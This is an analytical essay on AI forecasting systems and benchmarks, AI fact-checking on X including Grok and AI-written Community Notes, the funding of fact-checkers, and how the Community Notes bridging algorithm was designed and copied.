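Metaculus pays a team of people with excellent records, its Pro Forecasters, to answer some of the same questions as the bots. It then compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the best bots. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far:

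| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress for four seasons and then nearly caught up. The last two results don't prove that the teams are equal, because each season has few questions. Spring had 99, and the margin of error ran from −4.9 to 2.4. Individual people still have a small edge. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately in summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

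The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. In July 2026 it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, but the Institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

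A program could also score well on part of the benchmark by copying market prices, so those scores may not measure judgement. About half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants see the current price, which is itself a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A forecaster therefore probably adds most on questions that have no market.

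### What a scaffold adds to the same model

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the top five bots with custom scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question in autumn 2025. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month as better models came out, so Metaculus equates good scaffolding with around nine months of model progress, though the same figures are consistent with about 6 to 12 months. The top five in any tournament have usually had some luck, so a typical careful scaffold probably adds less.

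A nine-month advantage can last longer than nine months. If the scaffold still adds 8 points to each new model, its users stay ahead for as long as someone maintains it. In programming, some scaffolds seemed to lose half their benefit within a few months as models improved. Forecasting may be different, but the evidence is hard to interpret.

The rankings of Metaculus' own bots suggest that scaffolds have become more important. The best of these bots came 4th and 6th in the two tournaments of 2024, then 1st and 2nd in the first half of 2025. In autumn 2025 the best came 10th. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20.

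But some of the other entrants' models changed too. In the early seasons, many of them used weaker models, so a simple bot with the best model could win even if scaffolds helped. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 builders who answered a survey used a frontier model. The following spring, Metaculus' own bots may have been at a disadvantage, because their best entry used GPT-5.1 while some rivals used GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. At 0.9 points a month, a model four months newer would score 3.6 points higher without any scaffold. To measure the change properly, Metaculus would have to run its simple prompt and the season's best scaffolds on the same model every time.

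The difference was small in one 2025 contest with 2,975 entrants, most of them human. GreeneiBot2, a custom bot that later won the spring tournament, came 9th. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* records that a Metaculus bot running OpenAI's older o1 came 11th. A later post on the same blog, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems. The lead may have shrunk from nine months, but the six-month figure is one writer's impression and the nine-month figure was a rough estimate.

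It is also unclear which parts of a scaffold help. Among the autumn prize winners, bots tended to score better if they never gave extremely high or low probabilities (correlation 0.48) or if they carefully calculated how often similar events had happened before (correlation 0.38). In spring, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found correlations of about zero for both in a broader group of bots. It tested 33 features of the bots and their development, and none had a statistically significant link with accuracy after correction for the number of tests.

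A charity building forecasting systems would be competing with people who need very little money. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath, built it in less than 150 hours. He spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The article doesn't name the model he used, so his choice of model may explain some of his advantage. He may also have been lucky in this one cup, but hobbyists regularly do well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists hobbyists as the makers of seven of the top ten bots.

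Suppose a charity pays for a forecasting system that is six months ahead of the general assistants. If several startups and hobbyists have systems that are just as far ahead, most of the charity's users could have used one of those instead, so the system's counterfactual lead is close to zero. The charity might still do some good by making its system free or publishing the code, but nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, is already open source.

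### Scoring the forecasters

Buyers need to know which of the many forecasting systems to trust, and sellers are not neutral judges of their own products. FutureSearch told journalists that its portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. These results may reflect real skill, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk to a newspaper. A tournament reduces this selection bias because it also publishes the losers' scores.

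Metaculus, now a public benefit corporation, runs FutureEval, which includes a leaderboard of general models, tournaments with $175,000 in prizes a year, and comparisons with people (Metaculus, 2026). Companies would probably be least likely to replace the comparisons with people, because these require experts to spend time on questions that a bot can answer for a dollar or two, and the results may reflect badly on the company selling the bot.

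Writing the questions by hand is also a lot of work. ForecastBench automates about half of it. Software takes a series from a public database, such as one of economic statistics or armed conflicts, and inserts it into a template. The resulting question might be whether a country's unemployment rate will be higher on 1 March than it is today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the system adds questions and checks for answers every night. But such questions favour AI, which can look up large amounts of past data very quickly.

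Language models could write more varied questions. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden imagines some models writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecasting the answers, and others grading the forecasts once the paper is out. He expects this work to outlast any particular forecaster because it relies on computing power instead of human knowledge, in line with Sutton's bitter lesson. A million questions with known answers can train or test any model, and they become more useful as computing gets cheaper.

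I think he was right about the value of the questions, but companies have noticed their value too. Mantic, a British startup, trained an open-weight model for forecasting and raised its score on past questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's co-founder says the most advanced systems can write their own questions. A charity would therefore add most by publishing its questions and answers, since a private set mainly helps its owner.

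Researchers can get answers sooner by asking about the past. They take a model whose training data ends in June, give it only news from before September, and ask what happened in October. This works only if the model sees no later information, which can leak in when a newspaper updates an article without changing its date or a search engine records the wrong date. Telling a model to ignore later information in its training data doesn't work well. In one test that Metaculus cites, Brier scores differed by 52% between models told to ignore the answers in their training data and models whose training data didn't contain them.

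A small leak of answers can change a study's conclusion. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. A system no better than the crowd would get about 0.0933 if it had seen the answers to 2% of typical questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* says leakage was plausible and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Phan and colleagues had also corrected the system's probabilities for past errors, but not the crowd's.

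Lu guarded against leaks by collecting the news for 130 questions on the day each one opened. The models did about as well on these as on the main set, for which Lu had collected the news afterwards. That is reassuring, but such a set takes months to build and can't cover events that are already over. Forethought thinks that data infrastructure may be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting, and gives the example of models trained only on text from before a strict cut-off date. Researchers could use a model trained on nothing written after 2010, for instance, to test ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years.

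Finnveden suggests that developers could train models on text in chronological order and keep copies from different dates, which would be difficult for a charity to do alone. A developer has to decide to do this before starting a large training run, and will want evidence that it doesn't make the model worse. An outside group could provide that evidence by testing the method on small models, and could do the dull but necessary work of dating old web pages.

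Frontier developers pay some attention to forecasting benchmarks. xAI and Google DeepMind have both submitted systems to ForecastBench, and the Forecasting Research Institute ranks these systems among those that have probably matched superforecasters. An entry shows that a company wants to measure its model, or perhaps advertise it, but not that the company trained on the questions or would have worked less on forecasting if the benchmark hadn't existed.

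Existing benchmarks also leave out many of the questions a worried government would want to ask. Its officials need conditional forecasts, which estimate how a policy would change the risk. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's later post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now studying conditional questions with a computer strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Both people and bots have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a good forecasting record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to the questions that matter most to safety-motivated projects.

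### Who pays, and who uses the forecasts

80,000 Hours expects the market to serve traders much better than people with other forecasting questions, because a hedge fund that knows the likely price of oil can profit from it, and profits more if nobody else knows. A good forecast of whether a new law will make AI development safer could help millions of people, but each of them has little reason to pay for it, especially if they can read it for free once someone else has paid.

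Current sales partly support this. Preseen's co-founder said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, and some Mantic customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. But Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry.

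The same systems also answer public questions. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published the free website *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It includes forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with forecasts from experts and Metaculus users. The startups may have contributed partly for publicity, in which case they could lose interest once they are well known. Even so, 80,000 Hours' argument now seems too pessimistic about supply, because finance can pay to develop a general forecaster, and answering another question on any topic then costs very little.

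A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For forecasts on 1,000 questions about AI policy, a charity would pay $10 million at $10,000 each, or $5,000 at $5 each. The charity wouldn't need its own forecaster, but it would need someone who can choose useful questions, which the finance industry gives people little reason to do.

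A forecasting system also needs people who will use its forecasts. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen says that the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts. Human forecasting has had this problem for years. Finnveden suspects that human forecasting never became widespread because forecasting skill alone didn't let outsiders outperform experienced professionals, and because professions are slow to change their habits. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people already measure AI with numbers and AI will eventually have many other advantages over experts.

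There is little public evidence yet that AI forecasting is changing important decisions. Mantic "worked for" the British government, which could mean that ministers rely on its forecasts or that one department ran a short trial. The Hürriyet article doesn't identify any of the customers it describes as an AI developer. xAI and Google DeepMind clearly have people working on forecasting, but a benchmark entry doesn't show whether executives consult the system before releasing a new model.

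Finnveden particularly wants AI companies to use such tools, because their decisions could matter a lot and they will have the strongest models before anyone else. He suggests starting a forecasting team inside a company or working closely with its staff from outside. When he wrote this in 2024, he worried most that the technology might not be good enough to help. It probably is now good enough for questions that will be settled within a few months. But an executive deciding whether to delay a model needs to know how much the delay would reduce the risk, and no tournament has shown that a bot can answer that.

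## Fact-checking tools

People can dispute a fact-check for years, whereas a forecast can be scored once the event has happened. People still ask chatbots for fact-checks. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true.

Suppose a minister says on the radio that hospital waiting lists have fallen by a fifth since March. A fact-checking system first has to pick that sentence out of the morning's broadcasts and recognise that figures could confirm or refute it. It then looks for an earlier check of the same claim, because politicians often repeat claims. If it finds none, it has to gather evidence, reach a verdict, and get the verdict to people who heard the minister.

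Full Fact, a British charity, has worked for years on the first two steps. According to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter, its software reads headlines, transcribes broadcasts, scans social media, and flags the claims most likely to mislead people or cause harm. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* adds that the tools also spot repeats of claims the charity has already checked. The tools are meant to help human fact-checkers, who still decide what to publish.

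A general assistant now does most of the middle steps by itself. Given the minister's sentence, it can search for official figures and earlier fact-checks, compare them with the claim, and give a verdict within minutes. It won't monitor the radio for a newsroom unless somebody builds software for that, and its answer may reach only the person who asked.

X users help find claims to check by asking Grok about posts. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* describes a free public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok. The premise is that many requests are a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of how Grok answers.

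### How accurate the assistants are

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.6 million English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. Nearly all were addressed to Grok, though some went to a bot run by the search company Perplexity.

In an early version of the study, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the professionals agreed with each other on 64.0%. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same project, which are 57.9% and 59.3% on 188 posts. Grok did almost as well in the larger sample as a second professional would have, but partly because the professionals disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten.

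These averages can hide poor performance on breaking news, when little reliable material is available. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported problems during the fighting that June. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* says that in November both Grok and Google Lens misidentified fake images as showing a train attack at Huntingdon. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes similar trouble in March 2026, so better models had not solved the problem.

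Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts as true. Specialists confirm claims less often, with true or mostly true verdicts making up 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 29% of those at Snopes. Community Notes, X's system of corrections written and rated by volunteers, cannot display a note that confirms a post. So someone who doubts an accurate post may get more help from Grok than from any of the older systems.

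However, Grok's answers are hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. A specialised tool that showed the passage behind each verdict, as Elicit does for research papers, would have an advantage, though xAI could quickly copy the feature.

The effect of a fact-check also depends on how readers respond to it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that the fact-check came from Grok. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an earlier experiment in which the model identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make readers significantly better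 at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, readers believed the headline less.

### What a cheap verdict depends on

An AI assistant can check a claim cheaply because other people have already done the expensive investigation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Posts soon claimed that footage of the school came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, traced key footage to the school, and Grok then repeated its findings to people who asked.

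ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations in the 40 days before the ceasefire, and that Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, has reason to stress this connection. The count also shows only mentions, and some of Grok's answers might have been right without Factnameh. But in the first hours after a strike, Factnameh's work may be the only source an assistant can find.

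If Factnameh closed, Grok would still answer the question. It would just have less to base the answer on, and users might not notice.

Access to posts is also scarce, because the platform controls it. X lets outside developers run bots that write draft notes, but a new bot starts with a feed of about 430 candidate posts a day, while the largest feed has about 24,000. To get the largest feed, a bot must, among other things, have at least 100 more notes approved than rejected in the past 90 days. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, report these figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They also say that X forbids people from using its content to train or fine-tune a frontier model, while X's own bot uses a version of Grok specially trained on Community Notes data.

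Trust takes the longest to build, and it could do the most damage in fact-checking. Forethought worries that a poor early tool could keep its users, most of all when the tool tells people what is misinformation. Building a good tool currently takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but that advantage will shrink as AI takes over the development. Forethought therefore wants early tools whose workings outsiders can audit.

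### AI-written notes on X

X began letting bots write Community Notes in September 2025. A note still appears only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other approve it. One of the first bots was partly a safety-motivated project. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the blogger nathanpmyoung says his team's bot wrote the first AI note that raters approved. He doubts the team would have done the work without money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation.

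The bot is a simple scaffold. It sends a post to a Perplexity model, which searches the web and summarises what it finds. Claude then writes a note, checks that the linked page supports it, and filters out notes on jokes or trivial errors. The bot was "mediocre" by the blogger's own account, but people saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

The project was first, but it probably made AI notes arrive only slightly sooner. Two researchers at MIT had their own bot running by 1 November, so unless the project had encouraged them, AI notes would have arrived within about two months anyway. The project may have had more influence by publishing its code and reporting problems to other builders.

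*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most careful evidence about quality. It compared 1,614 notes by the MIT bot with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right, and minimal for posts about AI-generated content.

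But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The bot had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts that had both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes across the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker found the opposite pattern, but the results are compatible because people write notes about all sorts of posts, while bots get a selection that other users have already questioned. The most common complaint from raters who disliked an AI note was that the post didn't need one. The bots also cited Reuters, Snopes, AFP and PolitiFact heavily,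 so they depend on professional reporting much as Grok does.

These ratings measure whether people with different politics found a note helpful, which is probably related to whether it is true but doesn't measure that directly. Even a note that is never approved can do harm. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly said an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

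By June 2026, X's own bot was writing 52% of the notes X displayed. Outsiders had been in the system for less than a year when the platform became its largest writer. Nineteen outside and X-run accounts were still active, but Miller and colleagues do not say how many belonged to outsiders.

Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, and report that the number of displayed notes rose by 86% in a year. But some AI notes may have replaced human ones. If X displayed 100 notes a day before the bots arrived, it now displays 186. X's bot writes 52% of those, or about 97, which leaves 89 for people and other bots. This estimate is rough because the 52% is from June and the 86% runs to September. R Street also found that the number of notes people wrote held fairly steady until March.

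Grok may have reduced human effort before that. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, reported in Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than earlier trends predicted. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found no link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether the post later got a helpful note. Most posts that people ask about never get a note, so only a small part of what Grok now does can have replaced volunteers' work.

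### What platforms pay for and show

Google, a frontier developer, was until recently one of the main funders of specialised fact-checking tools. Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant* reports an early grant of $2 million over three years, which Full Fact shared with partners including fact-checkers in Africa and Argentina. In 2024 Full Fact received more than £1 million from Google or funds it supports, out of a total income of £2.9 million. About £443,000 of that was for its AI software.

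Google then cut or failed to renew all of this support. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably publishing fewer fact-checks. Full Fact owns the tools and is still developing them, but its *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports that members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network lost access because of the cuts, after over 25 organisations in the network had used the tools in a pilot.

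Full Fact's total income in 2025 was still about £3.05 million. It lists about £427,000 from individual donors and £343,000 from Meta, which pays it to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's decisions therefore also affect Full Fact's funding. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this fact-checking programme in the United States, and it has since replaced it there with its own version of Community Notes. It has kept the programme in other countries for now.

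The American change affected reach as well as income. Meta often showed a post to fewer people after a fact-checker had marked it false, but Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* reports that a note has no such effect, so a false post can spread further than before even if the notes are just as accurate. A charity can't easily replace Meta's labels with a better app because, as Full Fact's Mark Frankel told Tobitt, the labels reach people who would never visit a fact-checking website.

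Google also reduced fact-checkers' visibility. Publishers could use a format called ClaimReview to tag an article with the claim and the verdict, and Google would highlight both in its search results. It stopped in mid-2025, which affected fact-checkers from PolitiFact to Spain's Maldita, according to Poynter (2025). Ordinary search results can be a poor substitute. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes how Google presented the group's article on the size of a "Unite the Kingdom" march. The search result showed a passage from deep in the page, which made it seem that the march was about the Iraq war and that more than a million people had attended.

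Across the field, money seems to be a bigger problem than audience size. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations and found that 62% gained audience in 2025, but 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Grants have replaced Meta as the largest average source of income. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, for example, had relied mainly on Meta (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active projects, down from 464 in 2024. More than 30 stopped in 2025, and only 10 started.

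Philanthropic funding for original fact-checking seems less likely to replace money that companies would have spent anyway than funding for another tool that gives verdicts. The companies that might have paid for original fact-checking are withdrawing, though their assistants still use the results. It may also be cheap to make those results more useful to assistants, because some fact-checking organisations may be blocking AI companies' software from reading their websites without meaning to. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of these organisations blocked the software and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Some may block it deliberately, since an assistant that repeats their work can also take their readers.

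### A small improvement for many people

There is a good case for trying to improve the assistants instead of building separate tools. The 1.6 million requests to Grok and Perplexity come to about 200,000 a month. If a charity built a claim checker that handled 10,000 claims a month and was right 20 percentage points more often than those bots, it would produce 2,000 extra correct answers a month. Making the bots right one percentage point more often would produce as many, even counting only English-language requests on one platform.

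The comparison counts every answer equally, which favours the bots. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and that three-quarters of users asked Grok for something only once. If each Grok answer gets 44 views, the charity would need about 440 readers per answer to match a ten-point improvement in the bots. If the charity's users are journalists, each correct answer might reach thousands of readers.

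The charity also needs a way to cause the improvement. It could publish checks that assistants can use, as Factnameh does, or test the assistants publicly. Full Fact has a £400,000 grant for the first year of a benchmark that will score assistants on accuracy, sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. But the company might have made the same improvement anyway. In the early version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available through the API already agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. xAI could have improved the bot by using one of those versions.

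If a company makes a change that lowers its assistant's accuracy by one point, the same numbers imply 2,000 more wrong answers a month, and few users will be able to tell. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on public evaluation, which could cost less than building rival tools. I think this is right for fact-checking, provided that somebody also keeps paying people to investigate questions such as whether the footage came from Minab.

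## How designs, benchmarks and people move into large companies

Full Fact's benchmark will do little good unless the companies it scores respond to it. Lukas Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought calls this sort of work indirect, meaning that it produces demonstrations, tests and arguments that show decision-makers what AI systems will soon be able to do, so that they invest and prepare. Direct work tries to make the systems better at finding the truth, or to improve how people use and check them.

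Indirect work can succeed even if the product fails. Suppose a charity shows a ministry a forecasting system that beats the ministry's own analysts. A general assistant may overtake the system within a year, and the charity may close. But if the demonstration persuaded the ministry to hire people who can use and check AI forecasts, the ministry will still have them. Finnveden also hopes early demonstrations would make people worry about AI companies knowing much more than everyone else, and demand more transparency from them. An early system also starts building a track record, which could later help people decide how far to trust it.

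He is only moderately keen on this because he isn't sure that special demonstrations change minds. People may instead base their expectations on how clever the latest model seems, how it scores on other tests, or how fast AI is changing the world around them. I think this doubt has become more serious since he wrote. An official who uses a general assistant every day has already seen a lot of progress, so a charity's demonstration will probably surprise her only if it shows something she hadn't thought of trying.

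A company can also copy a project's design, run its software or hire its staff. The project then directly changes the company's product.

### What would prove it

Founders like to think that a famous product was partly their idea, and companies can easily forget where their ideas came from. A resemblance between two products doesn't prove that one influenced the other, because two teams with the same problem and the same training may reach the same design independently.

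Better evidence would be the company's own statement that it borrowed the idea, its reuse of the project's code, or a dated document showing that it knew about the project's work before making its decision. A statement from the project is weaker evidence because the project gains from the claim.

Even good evidence that a charity influenced a company doesn't show how much sooner the company got the idea as a result. A company may honestly credit a charity for an idea that one of the company's own engineers would have had a month later.

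### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections, is a good test case because its builders have published the algorithm and data and discussed at length how they made it. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) begins with a pilot called Birdwatch, which Twitter opened to 500 people in January 2021. A note counted as valid if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful." This rule was easy to understand, but a crowd of like-minded people could get a biased note through.

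The team replaced it with a rule that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula. A rating is 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and the software predicts it like this:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

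The general mean reflects how often people rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for people who rate everyone's notes generously. The last part is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the helpfulness that the other parts can't explain.

For example, say the general mean is 0.2 and two raters, Ana and Ben, both have a rater term of 0.1. Ana's viewpoint is −0.7 and Ben's is 0.7. These numbers are invented:

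| Note | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| Note with broad appeal | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ben will probably like both notes. If nine out of ten raters think like Ben, the partisan note gets 90% support and passes the old rule. It still fails the new rule, which uses only the note term, not the total. In 2022 that term had to be at least 0.40.

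The software estimates all these numbers together from people's past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It looks for values that make its predictions close to the actual ratings. It also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on note terms as on viewpoints, so it attributes a note's support to shared viewpoints wherever it can. A note gets a high note term only if people with different viewpoints rated it helpful.

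The 2022 version ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half the raters. They should catch careless and malicious people, but presumably also exclude some honest people who are often in the minority. X has since added other defences, such as treating people with nearly identical rating histories as one person.

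The team preferred missing a good note to showing a bad one, and the system still works that way. According to R Street, X displayed only about 9% of the notes people wrote. Baxter doesn't see this as a failure, because many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written. Some correct notes will also stay hidden because the two sides can't agree on them. Coleman answers that if half of a correct note's readers think it is biased, it may not inform them and could make them trust other notes less.

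### What the notes do

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw a post with a note chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the new algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of the simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

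The team used that survey to choose between algorithms, so it probably overstated the effect of the one they chose. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, but the survey included notes that had scored too low for Twitter to display, which may have lowered the figure. The effect in this survey did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Outside researchers have used the public data to study how notes affect posts. Baxter and colleagues cite two studies, which found that a note reduces resharing by 50% to 61% and increases deletions of the post by about 80%. Coleman, Baxter and Tang (2026) also give about 50% for resharing. They say that X doesn't show a post to fewer people because it has a note, so the drop comes from readers choosing not to share it.

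But the note has to arrive in time. One of the same studies found that notes had little effect on the overall spread of misleading posts, because half of a typical post's views come in the first 79 minutes. Suppose a note appears after five hours, about the median early in the Israel–Hamas war, and halves resharing from then on. If resharing also has a half-life of 79 minutes, 93% of it is over by then, and the note prevents less than 4% of all reshares. The builders reply that the posts that get notes are mostly viral ones, which keep spreading for many times longer. With a half-life of 12 hours, my guess at what they have in mind, the same note would prevent about 37%.

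Notes can also appear sooner now, about 20 minutes after a post, or immediately if the post reuses an image that already has a note. AI-written notes should reduce the delay further, since writing is one of the slow steps.

According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), earlier research found that the Community Notes algorithm was good at picking helpful notes at the moment of display, but little is known about how ratings change once everyone can see the notes.

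### Did Polis inspire it?

Polis is open-source software for discussions among large groups, first released in 2012 and now run by a nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. They can't reply to each other, which gives them little opportunity to insult one another. Polis groups people by their votes, then highlights the statements that people in every group tend to support. It became well known through vTaiwan, a project that used it to discuss new laws in Taiwan.

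Community Notes clearly resembles Polis, as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has often pointed out. In one interview, Tang called the design of Community Notes "heavily inspired" by Polis and described it as basically a joint effort. Tang said "directly inspired" in another interview, and "partly inspired" when giving X credit for the idea. Wired also reported the influence in 2022. But Tang promoted Polis for years, and its supporters would gain from the credit.

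The Birdwatch paper is the best document from the builders' side. Wojcik and colleagues name Polis as one of a few existing uses of bridging, and explain that their method places people along a continuous line, whereas Polis divides them into separate groups. The builders therefore knew about Polis by October 2022, but their algorithm had already been running for months. Since research papers normally cite related work, the citation doesn't show that they knew about Polis when they designed the algorithm.

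Baxter and colleagues, who built the system, give a different account, which doesn't mention Polis. They say Wikipedia made them think a crowd could be fast enough and large enough. They then spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, tried several other approaches, and picked bridging because it did best in their tests. When Tang interviewed Coleman and Baxter on stage in 2026 and asked what had led to the invention, Coleman didn't mention Polis either. He talked about following the 2016 election on Twitter and about the failure of earlier fact-checking programmes.

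They could easily have found the method without it. The formula is a type of matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending films or products, and Baxter had worked on recommendation systems at Twitter. A recommender uses the viewpoint part of the formula to find things that suit each user, while Birdwatch subtracts that part and keeps the rest.

I think Polis probably had some influence, if only by showing that large groups agree more than their arguments would lead you to expect. But the evidence doesn't establish that Polis changed the algorithm or made it arrive sooner. Wikipedia's influence is better documented because the builders acknowledge it, though they followed its example and did not take a formula from it.

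X publishes the program that scores notes, and Baxter says it now includes code that outsiders wrote and submitted. This meets the strictest test of influence, although he doesn't say how much they contributed or whether the notes improved.

Publishing everything so that anyone could reproduce the results also meant the team couldn't use private data, such as what people had liked or clicked on. It had to find disagreement in the ratings alone. Baxter thinks this made the algorithm harder to manipulate, because people who rate dishonestly end up promoting notes they don't want.

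### The copies

*Gaming Consensus*, a paper on how groups could manipulate crowdsourced fact-checking based on bridging, lists X, Meta, TikTok and Google as companies that have adopted it. According to the paper, only X and Meta have disclosed their algorithms, and both use matrix factorisation.

AOL's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's 'community notes' are inspired by Elon Musk's X* (2025) appeared in the week that Meta announced the change. Zuckerberg's statement, the timing and the shared name are together strong evidence that Meta took the idea from X. For TikTok and Google, the order of events makes imitation likely, but without published algorithms outsiders can't tell how much each company took or altered.

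X's open licence may have helped, because it allows almost any use of the code, including in a company's private products. Polis has a stricter licence, under which anyone who runs a modified version as an online service must offer its users the modified code. Many companies avoid software with that condition. The condition protects Polis from rivals that would use its code without sharing their changes, but a company that likes Polis may prefer to rebuild the idea, which would leave no trace of where it came from.

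Meta's most important change was to its own earlier fact-checking programme. Platformer reported in March 2025 that Meta would soon accept notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and would evaluate them for a while before publishing any. Meta said it expected notes to be less biased than the fact-checkers they replaced. Unlike the old labels, Meta's notes don't reduce a post's reach. Meta followed X in this, but X also stops people from earning money from their posts that have notes.

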